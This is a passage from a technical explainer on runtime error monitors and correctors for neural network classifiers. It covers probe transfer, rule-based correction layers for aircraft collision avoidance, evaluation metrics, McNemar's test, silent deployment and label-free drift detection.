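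Repeated repairs can make the alarm less sensitive. In another experiment, the researchers introduced one campaign after another into the same system. After each repair, RCV added the latest campaign to its definition of normal traffic. Five sequences produced 12 successful repairs in total. Three ended when the probes failed the test, and the other two ended when a new campaign did not trigger the alarm.

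The two undetected campaigns involved fraud and "material harm", which RCV had detected in every run when each arrived alone. When these two campaigns arrived, previous campaigns made up 54% and 43% of the traffic that RCV treated as normal. Without an alarm, the operator labels nothing, so nobody learns whether the new campaign is causing harm. Labelling a small random sample at regular intervals would reduce this risk.

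### Estimates that fail on new data

Probes can stop working altogether when the data change. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, had two language models write programs and then answer yes or no on whether each was correct. A probe on a hidden layer estimated whether that answer was right.

When the researchers trained and tested the probe on programming-contest problems, its AUROC was 70% for Qwen3-Coder and 83% for gpt-oss-20b. When they then tested it on practical tasks that use software libraries, its AUROC fell to 48% for both models, slightly worse than chance. An operator who flipped the answers with the lowest estimates on those tasks would have had no reason to expect an improvement.

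Changing the programming language lowered the AUROC less, from about 76% to 67% for Qwen3-Coder and from 77% to 67% for gpt-oss-20b. Campos and colleagues also tried a probe that used only six directions in the hidden layer, which they had trained to control the model's answer. When the language changed, this probe's score fell only from 76% to 73% with Qwen3-Coder, but it had no clear advantage with gpt-oss-20b or when the benchmark changed.

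Even after a change of language, the probes mostly learned which problems the model judged badly. They were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones on the same problem, with an AUROC of about 62% for Qwen3-Coder. This seriously limits flipping, which requires a decision about each answer. Campos and colleagues used their main probe for both yes and no answers, so separate probes might transfer better.

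### Flipping between two broad categories

The corrector by Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, described in the previous section, turns a task with many labels into a two-way decision between broad categories. It does not correct errors within a category, such as confusing two breeds of dog or two kinds of benign lesion, which they call "human-like". They call errors across categories "non-human", although they acknowledge that doctors make some of them too.

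The share of predictions in the right broad category rose from 90.0% to 90.8% for cats and dogs, from 85.5% to 90.4% for skin lesions, and from 91.0% to 92.1% for prostate tissue. The benefits were uneven, as the counts for each direction show:

| Test | Error | Before | After |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Skin lesions | Benign labelled malignant | 153 | 75 |
| Skin lesions | Malignant labelled benign | 67 | 70 |
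| Prostate tissue | Benign labelled malignant | 55 | 52 |
| Prostate tissue | Malignant labelled benign | 136 | 115 |
| Animals | Cat labelled dog | 848 | 705 |
| Animals | Dog labelled cat | 995 | 997 |

For skin lesions, the corrector cut false cancer warnings from 153 to 75 but raised the number of missed malignant lesions from 67 to 70. The 34.1% reduction given earlier weights both kinds of error equally. If missing a malignant lesion does $k$ times as much harm as a false warning, the total harm changes from $153+67k$ to $75+70k$, so the corrector reduces it only if $k$ is below 26. On prostate tissue, the corrector reduced both kinds of error, so it helped whatever their relative harm.

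On skin lesions, 75 more predictions ended up in the right broad category, but only 64 more had exactly the right label. Confusions within a category rose from 94 to 105. The overall result is still an improvement if the broad category determines the patient's treatment.

The corrector only slightly outperformed a simpler alternative. The researchers trained a network of the same type to separate benign from malignant lesions, and it was 89.4% accurate, compared with 90.4% for the corrected classifier. That is a difference of about 15 of the 1,512 test images. The corrector's main advantages are that it leaves the original classifier in place and still supplies the detailed label. It also takes only 0.1 milliseconds per image.

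### Flipping in one direction only

An operator who is mainly worried about one kind of error can flip only predictions of the label that produces it. In *Efficient Constrained Graph Search for Post-hoc Error Correction in Binary Classifiers*, Xu (2024) searches for a rule that removes as many errors of one kind as possible while limiting the number of correct predictions it flips. The rule is a short list of conditions, such as a salary above a certain level, and the system flips a prediction only if the input meets all of them.

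Each added condition can only reduce the number of flips, so it removes some harmful overrides but may also lose some useful corrections. The search keeps several promising conditions at each step because the best first condition may not lead to the best complete rule. It also allows more harmful overrides at first and tightens the limit as the rule grows. In one large test, a single condition would have cancelled 14.2% of the correct alarms. A rule with three conditions cancelled 2.8% of them and still removed 17.5% of the false alarms.

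In a small best-case example, a classifier raised 31 alarms, 20 of them correct and 11 false. A rule with one condition cancelled 10 of the false alarms and one correct one, which raised the share of correct alarms from 65% to 95%.

Xu also tested the method on eight public datasets. It reduced the targeted error on seven of them, whether the aim was to remove false alarms or to recover missed cases. A rule that stays within its limit on the data used to find it may exceed that limit on new data, so the operator needs to check it on separate labelled examples.

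## Can a monitor guarantee that the corrected output is safe?

A monitor can guarantee that its output obeys a rule if the rule is written down and a program can check it on every input, but it can't guarantee that the label is right. Most of the monitors described so far estimate how likely a prediction is to be wrong, and even the guarantees of Tyukin and colleagues hold only with a certain probability. A rule-based corrector instead checks each output against the rule and changes any that breaks it.

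Engineers could instead try to prove before release that a network never breaks the rule, but such proofs remain difficult for networks with more than a few million neurons, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025). If the proof fails, the network still needs correcting.

### Rules about how classes rank

Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification*, add a *self-correcting layer* after a classifier's final layer. It enforces *safe-ordering constraints*, which limit how the classes may rank under given conditions. Each constraint has the form

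$$P(x)\Rightarrow Q(f(x)),$$

where $P$ is a condition on the input $x$, and $Q$ is a requirement on the order of the scores $f(x)$. The requirement consists of comparisons such as $y_1<y_2$, joined by "and" or "or".

The main example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It was designed as a 2-gigabyte table that converts the positions and speeds of two aircraft into one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", which means no change, or a weak or strong turn to either side. Researchers compressed the table into 45 small neural networks, but most of these can violate safety rules that their developers wrote.

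Nine of the ten rules for ACAS Xu are safe-ordering constraints, and the tenth limits a raw score. Under one of the ordering rules, "clear of conflict" must not rank first if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The formal condition covers distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, directions within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, and speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second for the two aircraft.

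The full ranking matters because the sensors are imprecise. The system adds up each advisory's scores over several possible positions, so it can choose an advisory that ranks second in all of them.

### An example with four advisories

Suppose a simpler system has four advisories and two rules:

- If another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, "stay on course" must not rank first.
- If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "stay on course" must not rank last.

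The table shows one case for each rule:

| Advisory | Aircraft ahead: original score | Corrected score | Distant aircraft: original score | Corrected score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stay on course | 9 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Turn left | 4 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Turn right | 6 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Climb | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The layer works as follows:

1. It finds the rules whose conditions the input meets. If the scores already satisfy them, it leaves the output alone.
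2. Otherwise, it lists the ways to satisfy them. In the first case, "turn left", "turn right" or "climb" must outrank "stay on course".
3. It tries options that keep the network's top class first before any others, and skips options that contradict themselves, such as A above B and B above A.
4. It reorders the classes to fit the chosen option, then assigns the original scores in the new order.

In the first case, the layer puts "turn right" above "stay on course", and the aircraft turns right. The other two options would have produced the same advisory, because "turn right" had the highest score of the three alternatives. In the second case, the layer moves "stay on course" above "turn right", but "turn left" remains first.

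The correction gives the new top class the old top score, so a monitor that uses the top score to measure confidence should read it before the correction.

### What the proofs cover

Leino and colleagues prove three results for any network and any set of safe-ordering constraints:

- If some ranking satisfies every rule that applies to an input, the layer's output satisfies them all.
- The layer withholds its output only if no ranking satisfies them all.
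- The top label changes only if no permitted ranking puts it first.

A fourth result assumes that, for every input, the rules permit a ranking with the true label first. Under that assumption, the layer never makes a harmful override, because if the network's top label is right, the rules allow it to rank first and the layer keeps it there.

It follows that every label the layer replaces was wrong, so its flag precision is 100%. With two classes, the replacement must then be right, but with more classes, a replacement that the rules permit can still be wrong. The aircraft in the example obeys the rule by turning right, even if it should have turned left. If a badly written rule forbids the true label, the layer creates an error by enforcing the rule.

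The rules can also conflict, leaving no ranking that satisfies them all and so no output. Leino and colleagues consider a missing output unacceptable for an aircraft that needs continuous guidance, so engineers must make sure that some ranking satisfies all the rules for every possible input. The ACAS Xu rules meet this condition.

Some other systems enforce rules one after another, so the order matters. In a driving experiment from *PoSafeNet* (2026), giving lane-keeping priority over obstacle avoidance made collisions much worse, even though the car could satisfy each rule on its own.

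### Tests of the self-correcting layer

Of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, 36 could violate at least one of their rules. The proof guarantees that all 45 satisfy their rules once the layer is attached. ART, a training method that penalises rule violations, also produced 45 safe networks, but their accuracy was about 94%, compared with 100% for the self-correcting versions.

That 100% result provides no evidence about how good the layer's replacement advisories are. The original training data aren't public, so the test labels came from the uncorrected networks. The result therefore means that the layer left the top label unchanged on all 225,000 test points, none of which broke a rule that would have required a new top label.

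The second test used a network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Each of 500 rules required the same answer for every input close to a particular reference input. The original network provably satisfied 328 of the rules, the ART version 481, and the self-correcting version all 500. Accuracy was 99.9% with or without the self-correcting layer and 96.8% with ART. But each rule took its required answer from the network's prediction at the reference input. If that prediction was wrong, the rule would enforce the same mistake on every nearby input.

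The third test used CIFAR-100, which divides its 100 classes into 20 groups of five. The rule required the top five classes to all come from the same group. The original network broke this rule on about 98% of images, and the layer removed every violation without changing any image's top label.

This rule can make a ranking less useful. CIFAR-100 groups wolves with bears and lions, and foxes with raccoons and skunks. If the network mistakes a fox for a wolf, the layer removes "fox" from the top five, even if the network ranked it second.

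The layer added 0.26 milliseconds per input for ACAS Xu and about half a millisecond for the vehicle network. On CIFAR-100, it added 0.77 milliseconds to a network with 1 million parameters and 0.82 milliseconds to one with 24 million. The networks themselves are fast, so even these short delays made predictions take up to 12 times as long.

The delay depends mainly on the number of classes. Adding rules made little difference in practice, because the layer stops at the first combination of alternatives that works. Complex rules could still slow the layer down in theory, since four rules with four alternatives each can be combined in 256 ways.

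### Correcting gates

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly*, correct the network's internal values instead of its final scores. Most of the work happens before release:

1. A verification program tries to prove that the network obeys a rule throughout a region of possible inputs. If the proof fails, the method divides the region in two and tries again on each half.
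2. When it can't divide a failing region any further, it finds an input that breaks the rule and identifies the neuron with the most influence on the violation.
3. It makes a copy of the network in which that neuron has a different, fixed output. It adjusts more neurons if necessary, until the program can prove that the copy obeys the rule throughout the region.

At runtime, a *correcting gate* checks whether an input lies in one of the repaired regions. If so, it sends the input to the altered copy of the network for that region. All other inputs go to the original network.

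Dong and colleagues attempted 36 repairs on ACAS Xu networks, each involving 2 to 22 regions. They repaired 98.46% of the regions, changing about three neurons per region on average. For the remaining regions, they suggest raising an alarm whenever an input falls inside one. A repair took about six minutes on average, almost all of it spent on verification.

The self-correcting layer is the better choice for rules about rankings. It needs no verification program and works on every input. The gates, by contrast, made the ACAS Xu networks 2 to 20 times larger. The layer also leaves every output that obeys the rules unchanged, while the gated networks matched the originals on only 97.51% of test inputs where the original already obeyed the rule.

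In 34 of the 36 repairs, the original output broke the rule that "clear of conflict" must not rank last when the other aircraft is distant and slow. That violation can always be corrected without changing the top label, which may help explain why the self-correcting layer replaced no labels in the tests.

Limiting each repair to its own region is important because a repair can reduce accuracy elsewhere. When Dong and colleagues ran repaired image classifiers on ordinary test images from outside those regions, the largest digit-recognition network kept only 66% of its original accuracy on average.

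### Obeying the rule and being right

*CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) extends rule-based correction to outputs made up of many linked choices, such as the steps of a route. Its correction layer goes through the choices in a fixed order. For each one, it keeps the network's preferred value if the rules allow it given the earlier choices, and otherwise takes the most probable value the rules allow. A preparatory calculation excludes values that would leave no valid option later. The time this takes can grow exponentially with the number of choices that depend on one another.

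One test asked a network to find the cheapest path across a map from the computer game Warcraft II. A path was valid if it was connected, stayed on the map and reached the goal. The table shows the effect of adding the layer to a network trained without it:

| Map size | Valid paths before | Valid paths after | Cheapest paths before | Cheapest paths after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 12 × 12 | 62.5% | 100% | 59.7% | 78.3% |
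| 30 × 30 | 6.4% | 100% | 5.1% | 11.5% |

About half of the paths that the layer made valid on the small maps also had the lowest cost, compared with only about 7% on the large maps. The rule doesn't account for cost, so only the network's probabilities guide the layer towards a low-cost path.

A rule can guarantee the right label only if it specifies that label for every input. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) do this for two simplified aircraft collision-avoidance systems. They already had a table with the right advisory for every point on a grid of possible inputs. They ran the networks on every point and stored the right advisory wherever a network got it wrong. In use, a program checks these stored exceptions before consulting the network.

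The networks alone matched the table at 99.65% of grid points for horizontal manoeuvres and 97.77% for vertical ones. With the stored exceptions, both systems matched it at every point. The vertical system has about 36 million points, so it needed roughly 800,000 exceptions.

Real positions usually fall between grid points. The system rounds them to the nearest point, but the guarantee doesn't show that the advisory for that point is also right for the actual position. The method also requires a complete table of right answers and uses the network only to save memory. No such table exists for photographs or chatbot messages.

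### Conditions that a program can't check

Safe-ordering constraints suit ACAS Xu because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. A photograph consists of pixel values, and nobody knows how to write "a pedestrian is ahead" as a formula over pixels. A second classifier could check for pedestrians, but the rule would not apply whenever that classifier missed one. Similarly, a program can reliably check whether a message contains a particular phrase, but not whether it asks for help with a crime.

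Rules about the output alone avoid this problem. A program can check that an image labelled "wolf" is also labelled "animal", or that a list of recommended drugs contains no dangerous pair. These rules can't catch errors that satisfy them, such as a fox labelled both "wolf" and "animal". Learned rules, like those that *Prophecy* (2025) derives from neuron activations to predict errors, can cover more tasks, but their predictions can be wrong.

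Even precise rules can leave gaps. The ACAS Xu rule about approaching aircraft doesn't apply at 1,400 feet, so "clear of conflict" could rank first there without breaking it. *CAffNet* (2026), which describes another method for building constraints into networks, warns that its guarantees don't show that the list of constraints is complete.

### When each output is safe but the sequence isn't

An aircraft can follow a series of advisories that each obey the rules and still end up in a collision. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from near-collisions to see whether the networks' advisories could lead there from a safe distance. They found paths that did, even assuming perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder flying in a straight line. The networks had no corrector, but enforcing rules on one output at a time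 wouldn't necessarily prevent such paths.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) addresses this problem for systems that choose a sequence of actions. In these systems, blocking only the final unsafe action can be too late. A car, for example, may already be going too fast to stop. The paper's method, ReachECO, calculates which states the system could reach. If any are unsafe, it searches backwards for an earlier action that would avoid them. It then changes the controller's action only in the affected regions, much like a correcting gate.

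ReachECO repaired unsafe controllers in three simulated control tasks. Its guarantee depends on a model that covers every way the vehicle could move. If the search finds no safe alternative, the method reports that it can't certify the controller, though the controller may still be safe.

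## How is a monitor tested before and after release?

Before release, engineers run the classifier with and without its monitor on the same labelled inputs and count the errors that the monitor stops, misses and causes. After release, true labels are scarce, so operators can log the monitor's decisions without acting on them, check random samples by hand, and run statistical tests for drift.

### Three measures for a monitored classifier

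A monitor that works well with one classifier may fail with another, because the two classifiers make different mistakes. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, therefore treat a test result as valid only for one monitor, one classifier and one set of operating conditions. They score each outcome for safety, $S$, and for progress with the system's task, $M$, and average three differences over all inputs:

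- **Safety gain** is $S$ with the monitor minus $S$ without it.
- **Residual hazard** is $S$ for a perfect classifier minus $S$ with the monitor.
- **Availability cost** is $M$ without the monitor minus $M$ with it.

These become simple counts if the system withholds every flagged label and all errors are equally harmful. Suppose a test of 1,000 inputs gives these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
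|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Classifier wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Classifier right | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The safety gain is 60/1,000, or 0.060. The residual hazard is 0.040 and the availability cost is 0.045. Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the hazard of the classifier alone, here 0.100. A residual hazard of 0.040 would be a large improvement for a classifier that is wrong half the time and no improvement for one that is wrong 4% of the time.

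If this were a binary task and the monitor flipped the flagged labels, it would correct 60 errors but make 45 correct labels wrong. The safety gain would be only 0.015 and the residual hazard 0.085. The availability cost would be zero because every input would still get a label.

### From single images to whole journeys

Counts of individual predictions can be misleading when one flag affects everything that follows. Guerin and colleagues showed this with a simulated car whose camera software looks for pedestrians. In each run, a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. The monitor checks image contrast and whether detections are consistent from one frame to the next, and the car stops as soon as the monitor raises a flag. The team ran the scene 53 times, mostly with image disturbances such as smoke, sun glare or missing pixels.

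| How they counted | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Errors in single frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

On individual frames, the monitor caught about three-quarters of the errors and rarely rejected a good frame. But it prevented only half the accidents, and the car lost 80% of its driving time. A run lasted up to 220 frames, and a single false alarm ended it.

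In a second experiment, a drone had to choose an emergency landing zone. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when judged on individual zones, but only about a third when judged on where the drone landed. When the monitor rejected every zone, the drone opened its parachute wherever it was, which could be worse than landing in a safe zone that the monitor had wrongly rejected.

A vehicle or robot needs tests both in simulation and on recorded images of real scenes. Simulators let engineers replay the same scene with and without a monitor, but they leave out some of the unexpected events of real operation. Recorded images are more realistic, though according to *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, they never cover every threat a system might meet.

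### Why detecting unfamiliar inputs is the wrong test

Researchers often test a monitor by mixing familiar and unfamiliar inputs and measuring how well it separates them. Guérin and colleagues tested whether this measure predicts how well a monitor finds errors. They paired each of three image collections with nine unfamiliar sets: three with new categories, three with brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three with adversarial examples. Using two networks gave them 54 test cases.

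They first simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, using the known origin of each image. Even when the unfamiliar images came from new categories, which the classifier was bound to get wrong, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of the classifier's errors. It did worse on altered images and adversarial examples, where it also rejected many correct predictions.

The mix of test inputs probably inflated the detector's score. Suppose a test contains 10,000 familiar images, 5% of them mislabelled by the classifier, and 10,000 images from unknown categories. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs catches all 10,000 errors in the second group but misses the 500 in the first, so it detects 95% of all errors. If only 1% of inputs came from unknown categories, as might happen in normal use, the same detector would catch 17% of all errors.

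The researchers then compared six real monitors, two of which read hidden features and four of which read output scores. The rankings differed depending on whether the researchers measured detection of errors or of unfamiliar inputs. Outside-the-Box, which stores boxes of normal feature values, had the highest detection rate for errors but not for unfamiliar inputs. The benefits of ReAct, a technique that clips the largest values in the last layer, were clearest when the researchers measured error detection. A developer who chose a monitor for its ability to detect unfamiliar inputs could therefore miss the one that detects errors best.

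The same study supports leaving misclassified images out of the data used to build a monitor. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. These images often had unusual feature vectors, so a box had to be much larger to include them. Removing such images raised the average detection rate of a simple one-box monitor from 75% to 77%. Flag precision stayed at about 68%, although a statistical test found a very slight decline.

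*Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) suggests that it may be enough to test whether a correctness monitor flags artificially altered data as unfamiliar. This test is useful for checking that the software works, but it doesn't measure how many of the classifier's errors the monitor will catch.

### The runway test

Dario and colleagues applied the three measures to their runway detector, using 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen in training. They counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway, placed it inaccurately or reported one that wasn't there. The three monitors, described in the first section, check the aircraft's position, the image's general appearance and values inside the network. The last column of the table is calculated from the published figures.

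| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Position | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| Image | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| Internal | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
| Position and image | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 19.5% |
| Position and internal | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 17.6% |
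| Image and internal | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 18.0% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

The position and internal checks were the best pair. They cut the residual hazard from 0.202 to 0.127 but reduced availability by about 0.20. Adding the image check lowered the hazard to 0.105, but the system then rejected 41% of all images.

Most of this improvement came from accepting fewer images. Rejecting 41% of images at random would have produced a safety gain of about 0.08, compared with 0.097 for the three monitors. The error rate among accepted images barely changed, and adding the image check to the best pair didn't lower it. The separate monitors' gains nearly add up to their combined gain. Dario and colleagues take this as evidence that the monitors complement one another, but gains from random rejection would nearly add up too.

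The position check is meant to reject approaches that the system was not designed to handle, even if the network finds the runway. Dario and colleagues consider the availability too low for safety-critical use.

They also tested the image and internal checks on corrupted copies of the same images. The position check can't detect such corruption, because the aircraft's recorded position doesn't change. All the figures in this table are shares of all images:

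| Corruption | Errors, no monitor | Errors left, image check | Correct images rejected, image check | Errors left, internal check | Correct images rejected, internal check |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Light fog | 0.242 | 0.153 | 0.311 | 0.192 | 0.076 |
| Medium frosted blur | 0.386 | 0.327 | 0.134 | 0.326 | 0.108 |
| Light random noise | 0.319 | 0.000 | 0.679 | 0.280 | 0.114 |
| Heavy random noise | 0.816 | 0.000 | 0.184 | 0.769 | 0.085 |

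The image check removed every error caused by random noise, but only by rejecting nearly every noisy image. With light noise, the network had classified about two-thirds of the rejected images correctly. Dario and colleagues accept this because such corruption is rare. Frosted blur affected the measured image properties less, and the check missed most of the resulting errors.

The internal check did worse than chance on heavy noise. It flagged about 46% of the network's correct results but only 6% of its wrong ones. This is probably because the check uses values attached to each runway the network detects. If noise hides the runway completely, the network detects nothing, so there are no values to check.

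### A procedure for testing corrections

A monitor that replaces labels needs a stricter test than one that raises alarms, because it can create errors. The following procedure works for any frozen classifier:

1. **Divide the labelled data into three parts.** Use one to fit the corrector, one to choose its thresholds and one for the final test. Keep closely related examples together. Dario and colleagues put all images of a runway in the same part, because a network that has seen one has almost seen the others.
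2. **Fix every setting before the final test.** An engineer who adjusts a threshold after seeing the test results needs new test data. Reusing examples may be why the pottery corrector exceeded two of its error bounds.
3. **Run the classifier with and without the corrector on the same inputs.** Count the labels that change from wrong to right, $b$, and from right to wrong, $c$.
4. **Test whether the difference could be chance.**
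5. **Repeat the counts for each class and each operating condition.**

*McNemar's test* is the usual method for the fourth step. It ignores the inputs on which both versions were right or both were wrong, since these don't help to tell the versions apart. If the corrector had no effect on accuracy overall, each remaining change would be equally likely to be a fix or a harmful override, like the toss of a coin. The test statistic is

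$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c},$$

and with a reasonable number of changes, chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time. With fewer than about 25 changes, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly.

The approximate counts given earlier for SelfChecker, the corrector that lets a network's layers vote, show why this matters:

| Network and data | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Statistic | Conclusion |
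|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| VGG-16, digits | 65 | 31 | 12.0 | Improvement |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 131 | 107 | 2.4 | Unclear |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 62 | 59 | 0.1 | Unclear |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 426 | 493 | 4.9 | Harm |

SelfChecker raised accuracy in three of these four tests, but only the digit result rules out chance. McNemar's test also assumes that the inputs are independent. A hundred video frames of one misread signpost are not independent, and they amount to closer to one observation than a hundred.

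The test gives a fix and a harmful override equal weight. If a harmful override does three times as much harm as a fix prevents, the operator should compare the number of fixes, $b$, with three times the number of harmful overrides, $3c$. Separate counts for each class also matter because some errors do more harm than others. For example, an overall test of the skin-lesion corrector would show an improvement but not the slight rise in missed malignant lesions.

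### How many overrides should an operator check?

Suppose auditors check 300 randomly chosen overrides and find that none was harmful. The true rate of harmful overrides could still be close to 1%. At a rate of exactly 1%, the chance of finding none in 300 is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. In general, if auditors find none in $n$ independent cases, the highest rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence is

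$$1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

To show that fewer than 0.1% of overrides are harmful, testers would need to see about 3,000 overrides with no harmful ones. A corrector that overrides 2% of labels would need about 150,000 inputs to produce that many.

Dividing the sample weakens the evidence. If the 300 overrides are spread evenly over ten classes, each class has only 30, and its rate could be as high as 9.5%. The auditors must also judge the cases independently. To avoid automation bias, they should see the input without knowing which label came from the classifier and which from the corrector.

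### Running the monitor silently

After the laboratory tests, an operator can run the monitor on live inputs without letting it affect anything. Hospitals call this *silent deployment* or *shadow mode*. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* defines it as running the software in the background and logging its outputs where decision-makers don't see them. Researchers later compare the log with what happened to the patients.

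*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a trial of this kind at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. A model predicted how long each child would stay, and the researchers stored its predictions for 1,052 admissions from January to June 2024. They calculated its performance for each month, which can reveal a decline that a six-month average would hide.

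This method suits correctors particularly well. The system issues the classifier's original label and logs the label the corrector would have issued. Once the true labels are known, the operator has the same paired counts as in the laboratory, but from real traffic. The results can also help the operator choose the launch settings, as they did for the chest X-ray software in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*.

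A silent trial can't show how staff will react to the flags, because staff don't see them. They may ignore frequent alarms or trust a replacement label too much, so the operator has to study those reactions separately. A review of silent trials in medicine found huge variation in methods and a lack of clear guidelines, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

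### Auditing what the monitor didn't flag

Reviewing the cases that a deployed monitor flags shows its flag precision but not its detection rate, which also depends on errors that nobody has noticed. The operator therefore also needs to label a random sample of unflagged outputs. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues recommend keeping logs so that engineers can study the failures a monitor missed and recalibrate it.

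The samples need to be large. In every 10,000 images, the digit monitor from the first section flagged 44 errors and missed 75 among 9,799 unflagged predictions. An operator who checked 500 of the unflagged predictions would expect to find about four errors. Scaling up from four, the operator would estimate that the monitor had missed 78 errors and caught 36% of the total, close to the true 37%. But four errors are so few that the 95% range for the detection rate runs from about 18% to 67%.

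Checking more of the predictions that almost triggered a flag would usually find more errors for the same effort. The operator must then give those predictions less weight in the estimate, because they are overrepresented in the sample. The sample must also include some predictions that came nowhere near triggering a flag, because the errors the monitor is worst at detecting would be among them.

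### Detecting drift without labels

Audits take time, so operators also want an automatic warning when conditions change. The simplest tests compare recent scores with older ones. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) ran such a test on four chatbot safety classifiers. It detected 87% of the simulated changes, after about 40 steps on average when it compared 100 scores at a time. Most of these changes replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones, which alters the scores whether or not the classifier handles the new prompts correctly. Mixed traffic like that in real use made false alarms 5.4 times as common, unless the operator recalibrated the test on similar traffic.

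In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) try to detect only the changes that increase errors. They train a second model to estimate the first model's error on each input, then use labelled data to choose a threshold that separates large errors from small ones. After deployment, their test tracks the share of inputs whose estimated error is above the threshold. An existing runtime monitor could supply the estimates, since the method needs only a score that tends to rise with the error.

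Suppose that, on the labelled data, the second model correctly flags 8% of inputs as large errors and wrongly flags another 2%. After release, it flags 16% in total, up from 10%. If false flags still make up at most 2% of inputs, real large errors now make up at least 14%, up from 8%. The test raises an alarm when the increase is too big to be sampling error. Its margins account for continuous checking, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit.

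That guarantee depends on false flags not becoming more common. Amoukou and colleagues don't claim that this always holds, but they found only small violations in their experiments. A batch of odd-looking inputs that the classifier handles well could break the assumption and cause a false alarm. The second model uses only the inputs, so the test would also miss a change in the right answers if the inputs stayed the same, as when a company rewrites its content policy.

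Across thousands of artificial shifts on four datasets, the test detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the estimated errors directly detected only 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. The test worked even though the second model was quite inaccurate throughout, which suggests that a rough ranking of inputs is enough.

The results were weaker on real differences between places and years. The researchers trained income classifiers on 2014 census data from individual US states, then applied them to other states and later years. The test detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. The experiment counted any increase in error as harmful, so many of the missed shifts may have been minor. Even so, the lack of an alarm doesn't prove that nothing is wrong.

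### Using a few true labels

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, object that the assumptions behind label-free tests are hard to check. Their method uses a small number of true labels to correct a much larger number of machine-made ones. In its simplest form, the estimated error rate is

$$\hat R=\hat R_{\text{machine}}^{\text{large}}+\bigl(\hat R_{\text{true}}^{\text{small}}-\hat R_{\text{machine}}^{\text{small}}\bigr).$$

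Suppose a language model labels 10,000 recent cases, and by its labels the classifier is wrong on 6% of them. On another 200 cases that people have also labelled, the classifier is wrong on 9% by the true labels and 7% by the language model's. The language model's labels understate the error rate by 2 points, and adding these to the 6% gives a corrected estimate of 8%. As long as the 200 cases are a random sample of the same traffic, this estimate is right on average even if the language model labels badly, although bad labels make it less precise.

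Both this method and Amoukou and colleagues' test compare the average since monitoring began with the original level, so they can be slow to detect a change in a system that has run for a long time. Suppose a classifier's error rate is 5% for 100 days and then jumps to 15%, and the operator wants an alarm when the average exceeds 7%. Even if every error were known, the average wouldn't exceed 7% for another 25 days. Restarting the test regularly would shorten the delay, but each restart would add another chance of a false alarm.

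The main test in *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) needs the true label of every case it uses. The test gives each new case a score for how badly the model's prediction fits the true answer, then finds the share of earlier cases that scored at least as high. Without drift, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The test is in effect a series of bets, starting with \$1, that the shares will not be evenly spread. One possible bet multiplies the money by 1.4 when the share is 0.1 and by 0.6 when it is 0.9.

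If nothing has changed, these bets are fair, so the chance of ever turning \$1 into \$100 is at most 1%. Setting the alarm at \$100 therefore keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most 1%, however long the test runs. With the bet just described, 14 cases in a row with a share of 0.1 would trigger it.

A second test, which needs no labels, watches only the inputs. When it detects a change, WATCH gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new inputs. The two tests together help to identify the problem:

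| Input test | Main test | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Change | No alarm | A harmless change in the inputs |
| Change | Alarm | Inputs too different for the adjustment to work |
| No change | Alarm | A change in the right answers for similar inputs |

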